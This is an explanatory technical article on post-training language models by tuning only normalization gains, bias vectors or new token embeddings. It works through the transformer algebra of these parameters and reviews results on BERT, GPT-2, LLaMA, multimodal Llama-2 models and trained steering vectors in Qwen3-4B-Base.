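# Tuning only normalization, bias and embedding parameters to align language models

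## The parameters in question and how they act on a frozen model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers train it in two stages. Pretraining fits billions of weights to a very large body of text and produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions in the same style. Post-training is all the later training that shapes the model's behavior. It includes instruction tuning on examples of good replies, preference tuning on comparisons between better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs such as a correct answer to a math problem.

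Post-training usually updates every weight. This is called full fine-tuning, and it is the baseline for methods that use fewer resources. In some experiments, researchers instead freeze the base model and train only the gains of its normalization layers, some bias vectors, or the embeddings of a few new tokens. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that change a model's weights, its input, and its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes), and these small parameter sets include examples of all three. Gains act like changes to the weights, a new token's embedding is a trained piece of input, and a bias vector added inside the network alters the activations.

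Tuning these small sets of parameters works better than their size would suggest. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer of four models on math problems. Most of the models came close to the accuracy of full fine-tuning, and some exceeded it. Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning skills the pretrained network already had. Whether that follows depends on how so few parameters can change a frozen network, and much of that can be worked out with algebra.

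### The transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector of d numbers, the token's embedding. That vector starts the token's residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. Each layer, or block, has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, write the block as follows, with X for the stream at its start:

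Y = X + Attention(Norm(X))

Z = Y + MLP(Norm(Y))

Z then becomes the next block's X. After the last block, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry. This gives a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

An MLP is a collection of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum w·x of its input, passes it through a function that outputs roughly zero when the sum is negative, multiplies the result by an output vector, and adds that to the stream. A feature is a property of the text, such as being in French, that the network represents, typically as a direction in the stream.

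### LayerNorm, RMSNorm and the missing biases

The Norm steps keep the numbers in the stream at a stable size. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the first widely used version. In current notation, as in *LENS* (2026), it is

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε) + b

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The gain g and the bias b are learned vectors of d numbers each. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, argued that subtracting the mean contributes little, and dropped it:

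RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

They measured comparable quality and running times 7% to 64% shorter, depending on the model. RMSNorm has a gain and no bias. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that RMSNorm's output always lies on an ellipsoid centered at the origin, whose shape depends only on the gain. Tuning the gains therefore stretches or squeezes the ellipsoid along the coordinate axes. Tuning LayerNorm's bias could also move the ellipsoid's center.

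The original transformer used LayerNorm, but later models such as Meta's Llama use RMSNorm (*Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures*, 2025). Before Llama, experiments in *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) indicated that the learned gain and bias vectors raise the risk of overfitting and in most cases do not help. Some developers also removed the biases of the weight matrices because training was more stable without them, as Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür report in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023).

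Older models such as BERT already have bias terms that an experimenter can unfreeze. Qi, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-Efficient Tuning on Layer Normalization for Pre-trained Language Models*, trained LayerNorm's g and b, about 0.03% of the parameters of BERT-large. Llama-3.1-8B has gains but no bias terms, so an experimenter who wants to tune biases has to add them. Sinii and colleagues add a vector of d numbers to the residual stream at the end of every layer and train nothing else. The vectors start at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. Researchers call such an added bias vector a trained steering vector.

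### What a gain does to the next weight matrix

Write x̂ for the stream after division by its root mean square and before the gain. The next weight matrix W multiplies g ⊙ x̂, which is the same as diag(g) x̂, where diag(g) is the matrix with g on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. So

W (g ⊙ x̂) = (W diag(g)) x̂

and the gain multiplies column j of W by gⱼ. If training changes the gain by Δ, the effect is the same as adding W diag(Δ) to the weights. When W is invertible and no entry of Δ is zero, that matrix has full rank: it alters the output in d independent directions, although training set only d numbers. LoRA, which adds a product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix, has the reverse limitation. A LoRA of rank 4 changes the output in at most four directions, but training picks those directions freely.

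A gain lacks this freedom because it multiplies all entries of a column by the same factor. A neuron that weights dimension j twice as heavily as another neuron does will still do so afterwards. All matrices that read the output of one normalization layer also share its gain. In attention, these are the query, key and value matrices of every head. Since an attention score is the product of a query and a key, the gain enters the score twice. Doubling the gain on one dimension doubles the terms that pair this dimension with another and quadruples the term that pairs it with itself.

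In the 2016 design, Ba and colleagues normalized the summed inputs of the neurons, after the weight matrix, so each gain scaled the input of one neuron and each bias set one neuron's threshold. In the block above, normalization comes before the matrix, so each gain affects every neuron in the layer.

Gains and biases also have different gradients. Zhang and Sennrich derive the gradient for a bias as the error signal itself, and the gradient for a gain as the error signal times the normalized activation. A bias therefore responds to the average error signal over all tokens, while a gain changes only to the extent that the error signal correlates with the activation of its dimension.

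### What a constant vector does to neurons

Add a constant vector s to the input of a neuron with weights w, and the neuron's sum becomes

w·(x + s) = w·x + w·s

The term w·s is the same number for every input, so it shifts the neuron's threshold. A neuron that switched on only for a strong signal may now switch on for a weak one, or the reverse. One vector shifts the thresholds of all neurons in a layer at once, each by its own w·s. It also has less direct effects in later layers.

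This is exact when s enters after normalization, as the bias of LayerNorm does. An added bias vector usually enters the stream before normalization, so the division by the root mean square applies to x + s. The shift is then smaller for tokens whose stream vector is already large, and the contribution of x also changes a little. The difference can be large in practice. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues trained a single vector at one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers. The model averaged about 21% on six math benchmarks with the vector at layer 23 or 24, compared with 38% at layer 25. They traced the gap to the normalization at the entrance of layer 25, and inserting a vector just after that step largely closed it.

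### What a constant vector does to attention

An attention head computes three vectors from each token's input x: a query Qx, a key Kx and a value Vx. The output for token i is a weighted average of values,

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

and the weights aᵢⱼ come from a softmax over the scores (Q xᵢ)·(K xⱼ), up to a fixed scaling. They are positive and sum to one for each i. Now add s to every token's input and follow it along each path.

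In the values, the extra term is Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V s, which equals V s because the attention weights sum to one. It therefore adds the same constant to the output whichever tokens the head attends to.

A shift s in the queries adds the term (Q s)·(K xⱼ) to the score. This term depends on the attended token j but not on the attending token i, so certain tokens draw more attention from everywhere in the text. The softmax turns the term into a positive factor for each token. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) builds a similar term into the architecture, with one learned score per token that all queries share, and describes it as a gate.

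In the keys, the score gains (Q xᵢ)·(K s), which is the same for every j. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the output of a softmax, so the term has no effect. Namazifar and colleagues derived these three results for the bias terms of attention and checked them on RoBERTa-large, an older model from Facebook. When they replaced the trained key biases with random numbers between −5 and 5, accuracy on a sentiment task stayed at 96.4%. Doing the same to the query biases lowered it to 70.1%, and to the value biases, 49.1%.

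The cancellation in the keys occurs in RoBERTa, which adds position information to the embeddings, but not in most current models. Llama and Qwen use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, after the query and key matrices are applied. The rotation turns K s differently at each position, so the extra term no longer has the same value for every j, and a constant vector can make a head favor tokens at certain distances. In these models, s can therefore alter the attention pattern through both the queries and the keys.

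### How a new token's embedding reaches other tokens

Suppose an experimenter inserts a new token at position p and trains only its embedding. Every MLP works on one position at a time, and no other token has this embedding in its own stream, so attention is the only way out. Tokens before p cannot attend to it at all in a model that generates text from left to right. For a later token i in the first layer, let aᵢₚ be the weight that the head places on the new token. The weights must still sum to one, so all the others shrink by the factor 1 − aᵢₚ, and the head's output becomes

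oᵢ′ = (1 − aᵢₚ) oᵢ + aᵢₚ V xₚ

where xₚ is the new token's normalized embedding. With a weight of 0.2, the later token keeps 80% of its old attention output and receives a dose of V xₚ. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) gives the same decomposition for prefix-tuning, a relative of this method that trains vectors for every layer's attention: the prefix re-weights the original output and adds bias vectors that depend on the query.

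So a trained embedding works like a bias whose strength varies with the token that receives it. An added bias vector does not vary this way, since V s reaches every position in full. The same paper describes a tradeoff in this selectivity, because any attention the prefix takes is taken from the actual input.

Training sets only the initial value of xₚ, which the frozen blocks then transform layer by layer. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes this limit: a soft prompt (trained vectors that need not match any word) changes the model's state, whereas weight tuning can also change the rule by which the state updates. In its experiments, soft prompts consistently improved predictions but could not optimally adapt a predictor pretrained on coins of every possible bias to a setting with just two kinds of coin.

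### A small worked example

Suppose a stream has two dimensions and three inputs that are already normalized, A = (1, 1), B = (1.4, 0.2) and C = (0.2, 1.4). A neuron with weights w = (−2, 1) outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. Adding the constant vector s = (−0.5, 0.5) after normalization raises that sum by w·s = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for every input.

| Input | Sum before | Output before | Sum with s | Output with s |
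|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | −2.6 | 0 | −1.1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Adding the same vector switches the neuron on for A, leaves it off for B and strengthens it for C. The effects differ because of the neuron's threshold.

Suppose we change the gain in the last normalization before the unembedding, and the only candidate tokens are "Step", with unembedding row (1, 2), and "The", with row (3, 0.5). On input A, with both gains at 1, "Step" scores 3 and "The" scores 3.5, which gives probabilities of 38% and 62%. Raising the second gain to 1.5 changes the scores to 4 and 3.75, so "Step" now leads with 56% to 44%. On input B, whose second entry is small, the same change moves the scores only from 1.8 and 4.3 to 2.0 and 4.35, and "The" stays far ahead. In contrast, adding a constant at this point, such as the vector s from above, would move the gap between the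 two tokens by 1.75 on every input.

### How many numbers

For example, Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a width d of 4,096. It has two normalization layers per block and one at the end, 65 in all. The table compares the three kinds of parameters with a small LoRA.

| Trained parameters | Calculation | Count | Share of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new input embedding | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00005% |
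| One added bias vector per layer | 32 × 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.0016% |
| All normalization gains | 65 × 4,096 | 266,240 | 0.0033% |
| Rank-4 LoRA on one square matrix per layer | 32 × 2 × 4 × 4,096 | 1,048,576 | 0.013% |

If the model must also generate the new token, its row in the unembedding matrix adds another 4,096 parameters. A low parameter count limits how much training can store, but controls on random networks are needed to test whether so few parameters could still hold a new ability.

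### Rescaling, re-gating and new computation

The claim that post-training merely amplifies what is there needs sharper terms. Three are useful, and each has a case at its edge.

Rescaling makes an existing feature stronger or weaker without changing what it responds to. Gains do this exactly only if they multiply every dimension the feature occupies by the same factor. Doubling only the second gain in the example above makes the neuron with weights (−2, 1) behave like one with weights (−2, 2). Its sum rises from −1 to 0 on A and from 1 to 2.4 on C, which is not a uniform strengthening, because the neuron now responds to a different direction. A small change in direction is close enough to rescaling for most purposes, but there is no natural cutoff for how small it must be.

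Re-gating changes when an existing feature or neuron switches on, either by moving its threshold or by changing what a head attends to. The neuron that came on for input A is a simple case. A harder case is a neuron that fires on no text in the base model but does fire once a bias vector lifts it over its threshold. Its weights are unchanged, but later layers now receive a signal that no text produced in the base model.

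New computation means a function of the input that no part of the base model computed. Consider a neuron that adds two features, each either 0 or 1, and fires when the sum exceeds 1.5, so only when both are present. Adding a bias vector s with w·s = 1, where w is the neuron's input weights, lowers the threshold to 0.5, and the neuron now fires when either feature is present. This is re-gating and changes no weights, but it is also new computation unless another neuron or direction in the base model already represented "either feature is present". Only a search of the base model's activations can determine that.

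In *Steering LLM Reasoning*, Sinii and colleagues explicitly assume that a steering vector can only amplify features already in the network, not create new ones. Under that assumption, they take their scores as evidence of latent skills. Many researchers share this assumption. It may hold for the vectors that training finds in practice, but the algebra does not guarantee it, and high scores alone cannot test it.

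The scores themselves need a common measure. The share of the gain recovered (here "gain" means improvement in score, not the normalization parameter) is

(score with the small set tuned − base score) / (fully tuned score − base score)

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Sinii and colleagues report 1.08% for the base Llama-3.1-8B, 70.36% with one trained vector per layer and 76.49% after full fine-tuning. The vectors therefore recover 92% of the gain from full fine-tuning (69.28 / 75.41). On the harder MATH problems, the base model and the two versions trained on GSM8K scored 0.76%, 22.81% and 16.86%, respectively, a share of 137%.

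The share of the gap to full training that a method closes is sensitive to details that have little to do with ability. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, the best-known figure for the last-layer vector of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is 51%, measured when the model samples its answers from its predicted probabilities. When the model always takes the most likely token, the scores in the same paper give 66%. The base score matters just as much. The GSM8K experiment rewarded only correct answers inside a box, a formatting convention of math datasets, so a base score near 1% may partly reflect answers in the wrong form, and some of the 75-point gain may come from formatting. A high share also doesn't establish the mechanism, since two models can reach the same score in different ways.

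## Training only the gains and biases a model already has

Most experiments that train only gains or biases used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learned to fill in words hidden from a sentence, and it does not write text. To apply it to a task, researchers attach a small new output layer, the classifier, and train on labeled examples so that the model picks a label, such as "positive" for a movie review. This is very different from following instructions, but the BERT experiments included controls that later work on larger models left out.

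### Biases in BERT

Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021), in *BitFit*, froze all of BERT except its bias terms, which they trained on GLUE. GLUE is a collection of English tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, with 2,500 to 393,000 training examples per task. The table shows their averages over nine GLUE scores for BERT-base, and the share of the gain recovered, calculated from those averages. They also trained the classifier in every version.

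| Trained besides the classifier | Share of parameters | Average score | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 62.1 | 0% |
| Everything | 100% | 82.3 | 100% |
| All biases | 0.09% | 82.4 | 100% |
| Biases of MLP neurons and queries | 0.04% | 81.1 | 94% |
| Biases of MLP neurons | 0.03% | 80.0 | 89% |
| Biases of queries | 0.01% | 76.6 | 72% |
| Random individual parameters | 0.09% | 78.5 | 81% |
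| Random rows and columns of weight matrices | 0.09% | 79.5 | 86% |

Training only the biases matched full fine-tuning, and most of the effect came from the biases of the MLP neurons. Each MLP bias sets one neuron's threshold, so almost the only thing training changes is when each neuron activates. The key biases did not change during training, as the algebra of attention predicts for BERT.

Ben-Zaken and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning teaches a model new abilities or exposes those it learned in pretraining, and they took their results as support for the second view. In a control, training a random 0.09% of the parameters recovered 81% of the improvement, so almost any small set of parameters can produce most of it. This fits the idea that BERT already had the relevant knowledge, but it tells us little about biases in particular.

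Another reason for caution is that the classifier reads the vector of a single token at the start of the text. Part of the rise from 62 to 82 may therefore come from moving information that BERT had already computed into that token's vector. That would also be re-gating, but a model trained to write text may not need that kind.

The results also depended on the amount of data. On RTE, the smallest task, tuning only the biases beat full fine-tuning by 72.3 to 70.5. On the two largest it lost, by 81.4 to 83.5 on MNLI and 84.0 to 87.1 on QQP. Ben-Zaken and colleagues then trained on subsets of SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and again found that bias tuning did better on small subsets and full fine-tuning on large ones. If fine-tuning only exposed existing knowledge, and biases were enough to expose it, extra data should not favor the full model. With hundreds of thousands of examples,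 full fine-tuning therefore seems to learn something that the biases cannot express. Full fine-tuning also reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training data in most cases, while bias tuning had a much smaller gap between training and test error. Some of its advantage on small datasets probably comes from memorizing less.

### LayerNorm in BERT and GPT-2

Qi and colleagues, who trained only LayerNorm's gains and biases, compared their method with six others on eight language-understanding datasets. Their scores fell further below full fine-tuning than the BitFit results had. On BERT-large, LayerNorm tuning averaged 76.1, full fine-tuning 79.9, and tuning all of BERT's biases 74.8. LayerNorm tuning nearly matched full fine-tuning on SocIQA, a set of questions about social situations (63.3 against 63.4), but trailed by about ten points on CB, a small inference dataset (70.5 against 80.4).

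The comparison slightly favors the paper's own method, LayerNorm tuning, because it tried three learning rates (the step size of training) for that method and two for the others. The main comparison also has no frozen model, so the share of the improvement that LayerNorm tuning recovers is unknown.

One combination they tested was BitFit plus LayerNorm tuning. BitFit already trains LayerNorm's biases, so this added only the gains. On BERT-large, adding the gains raised the average from 74.8 to 76.8, with most of the increase on a single dataset, SICK.

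Qi and colleagues also trained GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI language model. On Samsum, a set of chat conversations to summarize, they measured how many words the generated summaries shared with human ones. Full fine-tuning scored 44.7, LayerNorm tuning 42.8 and bias tuning 39.3. On E2E, where the model turns structured data into sentences, full fine-tuning scored 65.1 and LayerNorm tuning 64.1. These are the early experiments closest to current language models, because GPT-2 generates text from left to right. But the tasks were narrow, and each had its own training set of 15,000 to 82,000 examples.

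ValizadehAslani and Liang (2024), in *LayerNorm*, approached the question from the other end. They fully fine-tuned BERT-large on each GLUE task and measured how far each component had moved, as the average absolute change per parameter. On most tasks, the LayerNorm at the output of each layer changed the most. This measure says little about how much each component contributed. It divides by the number of parameters, so a large weight matrix can change far more in total and still rank lower. (How much the gains of a modern decoder move in full post-training is a separate question, for the comparison of base and post-trained models.)

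They then trained only this output LayerNorm and the classifier, 51,202 parameters in all (1,024 gains and 1,024 biases in each of 24 layers, plus 2,050 parameters in a two-label classifier). As a control, they trained an equal number of randomly chosen parameters. Averaged over the nine development scores, full fine-tuning reached 85.5, all biases 84.2, the output LayerNorm 83.7 and the random set 80.0. The output LayerNorm's advantage over the random set was greatest on small datasets such as RTE, where it scored 74.0 to the random set's 60.7. On QQP, with 364,000 examples, the random set did slightly better.

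ValizadehAslani and Liang found no statistically significant difference between tuning only LayerNorm and tuning all biases, which have five times as many parameters. However, their test pooled scores from very different tasks, so the differences between tasks obscured those between methods. Tuning the biases scored higher in 15 of the 18 task-by-task comparisons on the development and test sets, mostly by around a point, so tuning LayerNorm alone works almost as well.

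They also computed each parameter's Fisher information, the average squared gradient before any fine-tuning, which estimates how strongly small changes to the parameter affect the output. It was higher for LayerNorm's biases than for its gains, and higher in the last layers than in the first. The lower value for gains seems at odds with the two extra points that Qi and colleagues got from adding them. But Fisher information describes the model only at the start of training, so a parameter that begins with little influence can still be useful later.

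How much gains contribute relative to biases matters for any extension to current models, because Llama's normalization has only gains. In BERT, only the BitFit combination above isolates the effect of gains.

In many cases, ValizadehAslani and Liang could use Fisher information to select a fraction of the LayerNorm parameters and train only those, with little loss in performance. The subset did not have to be chosen for each task, since one chosen from seven GLUE tasks also worked on the eighth. This may be because LayerNorm parameters act as general controls on features that many tasks use, or because the GLUE tasks resemble each other.

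Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks where the model chooses a label. Results on GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE dominate research on efficient fine-tuning in general, not just on LayerNorm, as *PEFT-Bench* (2025) notes in proposing a broader benchmark. Classification scores don't directly measure whether a model writes long replies, keeps to a style, refuses some requests and handles inputs unlike its training examples, all of which alignment requires.

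### Instruction tuning with more than gains and biases

In 2023, researchers began to apply the same idea to LLaMA, the family of text-generating models from Meta. The original LLaMA-Adapter had frozen the model and trained 1.2 million new parameters, mainly soft prompts in the upper layers, with a gate that started at zero and gradually let their influence in. Gao, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA-Adapter V2*, kept these prompts and unlocked further parameters throughout the network. They unfroze every normalization layer and gave each linear layer a bias b and a scale s:

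y = s · (Wx + b)

The biases start at zero and the scales at one. There are about 5 million new parameters. The biases on the MLP's linear layers give LLaMA's neurons adjustable thresholds, which they otherwise lack.

Gao and colleagues trained on 52,000 instructions with replies written by GPT-4, and trained a chat version on 80,000 conversations users had shared from ChatGPT. Their examples show a clear change in style. Asked for three ways to develop critical thinking, LLaMA-Adapter gave three short phrases, while their new version of it explained each suggestion in a few sentences. When GPT-4 graded replies to 80 questions, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA with 14 million trained parameters received a higher total score than ChatGPT and did better on 50 of them.

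These results don't isolate the effect of the gains, biases and scales, because the new version also had different training data from its predecessor and still had the soft prompts. Gao and colleagues compared it with Vicuna, a fully fine-tuned chatbot, but Vicuna's base model was a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, one-fifth the size of the new version's. GPT-4, which judged the replies, may prefer longer ones or ones in the style of the OpenAI models that produced the training data, and either preference would raise the score even if the model were no more capable.

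Gao and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter chatbot had a weak grasp of context, and that the 65-billion version answered much better. We would expect this if tuning mostly brings out what the base model can already do, but it is weak evidence because larger models usually do better under full fine-tuning as well.

LLaMA2-Accessory, an open-source toolkit for fine-tuning LLaMA models, has a run without the soft prompts. Its *Language-only Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* provides a training script and a finished model for tuning only the biases and normalization of LLaMA2-7B on the same kind of GPT-4-written instruction data. In design, this is the closest published run to the experiment needed to follow up on the BERT results. The developers list no scores, parameter count, or comparison with the base model or full fine-tuning. Anyone could still evaluate the released model,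 but that would not isolate the effect of the gains, because the biases were tuned too. For multi-turn conversations, the toolkit's recipe also adds LoRA.

### From text to images

The strongest claims for normalization tuning in a modern decoder come from models that answer questions about images. Such a model combines a vision encoder that turns an image into vectors, a connector that maps these vectors into the language model's embedding space, and the language model itself. In *Tuning LayerNorm in Attention*, Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2023) built such models from Vicuna-7B and from Llama 2 and its chat versions at 7 and 13 billion parameters. They write "LayerNorm", but these language models use RMSNorm, whose only parameters are gains.

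Training had two stages. The first trained the connector, a single linear layer, for three passes over a large set of captioned images. The second fine-tuned on 80,000 image-text examples for one pass, varying which parts of the language model could change. The abstract reports that LayerNorm tuning beats LoRA by an average of over 20% across five benchmarks at the 13B scale, with 41.9% fewer trainable parameters.

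That version also trained the connector, the word embeddings and the output head (the unembedding matrix), which together make up nearly all of its trainable parameters. At 13B, the headline version trained 2.50% of the model's parameters, and the gains were about 0.003% of the model. Zhao and colleagues also ran a simplified version that trained only the gains in the second stage. The table gives their scores for Llama-2-13B. The MME score, from a broad test of image understanding, is the sum of its two parts. The POPE score, from yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image, is the average of its three parts. COCO and Flickr30k score captions by their similarity to human ones, and VQAv2 consists of questions about images.

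| Trained in the second stage | Share of parameters | MME | VQAv2 | COCO | Flickr30k | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the language model, plus connector | 97.72% | 601.6 | 18.3 | 73.9 | 45.3 | 51.6 |
| LoRA, plus connector, embeddings and head | 4.30% | 590.1 | 16.1 | 68.8 | 43.7 | 50.7 |
| Gains, plus connector, embeddings and head | 2.50% | 703.5 | 15.3 | 82.9 | 48.4 | 62.7 |
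| Gains only | 0.003% | 588.7 | 18.6 | 68.3 | 43.0 | 56.8 |

The 20% is a relative improvement in scores, not 20 percentage points. The relative changes over the five columns average about 14% for this model and about 22% for Llama-2-Chat-13B, where a 62% rise on MME pulls up the average. The 20% figure thus depends heavily on one benchmark and on the chat model, which had already been post-trained.

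LoRA was also trained with the connector, embeddings and head unfrozen, so comparing it with the headline version is fair in that respect. The headline version, which trains the gains along with those parts, did better than LoRA, but that doesn't show that gains alone have this advantage. The gains-only version roughly ties with LoRA on three of the five benchmarks above and does better on VQAv2 and POPE. Zhao and colleagues put its average lead over LoRA at 4.3%. This is still a remarkable result for a method that changes so few numbers. It also uses 31.7 GB of memory in training at 13B, compared with 46.5 GB for LoRA.

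The gains-only version was less reliable across base models. With Llama-2-Chat-7B, its combined MME score was 541, about half of the 1,040 from full fine-tuning. It also inherited the connector from the first stage, so the language model was never adapted to images through gains alone. To test the connector's role, Zhao and colleagues trained only the gains or only the connector in the second stage. They report that freezing the connector lowered scores by 4.2% on the three captioning and question benchmarks and by 5.4% on MME, while freezing the gains lowered them by 15.6% and 9.2%. Their table shows much larger drops for some models, including Llama-2-7B, whose combined MME score fell by at least a quarter whether the connector or the gains stayed frozen.

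Several of the baselines look weak. POPE has equal numbers of yes and no answers, so guessing gives about 50%, and the fully fine-tuned Llama-2-13B scored 51.6%. It is easy to improve on a model that is nearly guessing, so the improvement is hard to interpret. Another problem is that Zhao and colleagues chose each method's learning rate from 11 values by its Flickr30k score, although Flickr30k is also one of the five benchmarks they report. This gives some advantage to methods that are sensitive to the learning rate, and they acknowledge that LayerNorm tuning is one of these methods. For one of their gains-only models, the Flickr30k score ranged from 21 to 43 across four learning rates.

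It is also odd that full fine-tuning lost so often. *Look Within or Beyond?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that full fine-tuning can reach every solution available to parameter-efficient methods, which train only a small number of parameters, but not vice versa. When training only the gains beats full fine-tuning, the cause must therefore lie in the training process. Full fine-tuning may have overfitted to 80,000 examples or damaged useful features. Training a small parameter set can be a good safeguard against these problems, but its better result is not evidence that the small set holds more ability.

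Zhao and colleagues offer a different explanation. They found that representations were less similar from layer to layer in gain-tuned models than in fully fine-tuned ones (an average similarity of 0.585 against 0.624 for Vicuna-7B), and take this as a sign of greater expressive power. But rescaling, re-gating or new computation could each produce this result, and they did not check which differences the base model already had.

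Zhao and colleagues also replaced CLIP, the standard vision encoder, with one trained only to classify images. CLIP learned to match images with text, so its vectors already carry information organized around language. With the new encoder, the headline version built on Llama-2-7B scored 66.2 on COCO captions, down from 88.9 with CLIP but still above the 47.8 from full fine-tuning. Its POPE score fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Much of what the multimodal model can do therefore depends on the encoder, and tuning the language model's gains did not make up for a less suitable one.

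### The missing experiment

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to train only the gains of a text-only decoder on chat, preference or reinforcement-learning data. This is the largest gap in the direct evidence. The BERT studies train gains together with biases and test classification. LLaMA-Adapter V2 adds soft prompts, and Zhao and colleagues' work uses images, so it also trains a connector. None of these studies tests whether training gains alone can turn a base model into an assistant, or how much of the effect of full post-training it could reproduce.

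Setting up LayerNorm tuning takes only a few lines of code. Hugging Face's *LayerNorm Tuning* documents an implementation for text-generating models, with Llama-2-7B as the example. A useful experiment would also need the scores of the frozen base model and of full fine-tuning, the random subsets that the BERT researchers used, and a measure besides a judge model's preference. Liu and colleagues still say it is unclear how well parameter-efficient methods in general work for reasoning and instruction following.

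LoRA's popularity may explain part of the neglect. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) counted 20,834 descriptions of shared models that name exactly one efficient fine-tuning method, and 98.4% of them name LoRA. Researchers who want to adapt a model efficiently already have a standard tool, so only those interested in what post-training does have much reason to train only the gains.

The same post reports a recent result for what is probably bias tuning in a text-generating base model. Hugging Face trained Llama-3.2-3B on worked math solutions and tested it on GSM8K. A method labeled BEFT reached 32.9%, compared with 48.1% for standard LoRA and 53.2% for a LoRA variant. The post does not define BEFT, but the label matches *BEFT* (2025), which trains selected bias terms and notes that the link between the choice of biases and performance is unclear. The post gives no score for the untrained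 model or for full fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of full fine-tuning's gain BEFT recovered. Hugging Face also concedes that its settings may favor some methods over others. Still, BEFT trails LoRA by 15 to 20 points, a much larger gap than in the GLUE experiments, where bias tuning nearly matched full fine-tuning. Bias-only training may be less effective when a model has to write out a chain of reasoning, or this particular recipe may be a poor one. Experiments with one added bias vector per layer give a better basis for deciding, because they test the same kind of parameter on math and compare it with full fine-tuning.

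## Training one added bias vector per layer

Adding a bias vector to each layer gives a modern decoder trainable constants like the bias terms built into BERT. The vectors start at zero or at very small random values, and the rest of the model stays frozen. Because a layer's last step is to add its MLP output to the residual stream, the vector has the same effect as a bias on the MLP's output matrix, and some implementations store it there.

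Most steering vectors are computed without training. Researchers run a model on two contrasting sets of text, such as positive and negative reviews, average the activations at one layer over each set, and use the difference between the averages. A trained vector comes from minimizing a loss, so its effect depends on the training signal. Researchers have used example conversations, preferences between replies, and correct answers to math problems as signals.

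### Training on conversations

An informal experiment on the forum LessWrong comes closest to turning a base model into an assistant with bias vectors alone. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* starts from the idea that a recent base model's training data may include enough text about AI assistants for a vector to make the model act like one. The experimenter added vectors to Qwen3-4B-Base, a 36-layer model from Alibaba, and trained them on next-token prediction using conversations from Tulu 3, a public instruction-tuning dataset from the Allen Institute for AI.

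Some runs had one vector at the end of each layer, about 92,000 parameters in all. Others had three per layer (after attention, after the MLP and at the end), or about 276,000. The last two are added to the residual stream at the same point, so only their sum matters, and the larger runs had only about 184,000 effective parameters. The experimenter noticed that these two vectors became nearly redundant as the data grew.

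| Run | Conversations | Limit on vector size | Vectors per layer | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | Penalty of 0.002 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5,000 | Length fixed at 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 20,000 | Penalty of 0.0008 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 20,000 | Length fixed at 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1,250 | Penalty of 0.002 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 1,250 | Penalty of 0.002 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 20,000 | Penalty of 0.002 | 3 | 3 |
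| 8 | 20,000, shuffled | Penalty of 0.002 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 100 | Penalty of 0.002 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 100 | Penalty of 0.002 | 3 | 15 |
| 11 | 1,250 | Penalty of 0.0000001 | 3 | 5 |

Runs 4 and 11 produced gibberish. Run 11 had almost no penalty on size and began with values a hundred times larger than the other runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, graded the remaining nine on 25 scripted tasks, such as a question about the capital of France with two follow-ups. It scored each run's model on following instructions, helpfulness, coherence, and whether it ended its turn with the end-of-text token. A test stopped early if the model being tested began writing the user's next message.

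The best vectors came close to Qwen3-4B, Alibaba's own post-trained version, and the steered model consistently referred to itself as an AI assistant. Its main weakness was failing to end its turns, though it ended them far more often than the base model did. With the vectors from run 6 at 1.5 times their trained strength, it usually lasted six to eight exchanges before it started writing both sides of the conversation. It failed sooner on repetitive requests, such as a series of sums.

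Turn endings may be hard to learn because the added vector is the same at every position, while the end token is right at only one position in a reply. The vector can make the end token more likely everywhere, but the frozen network then has to determine when the reply is complete. When the experimenter multiplied the vectors by about four, the model ended its reply immediately, as we would expect from a constant push toward the end token. The training data may also have contributed, since memory limits cut the training sequences to 256 tokens and many long replies probably lost their endings.

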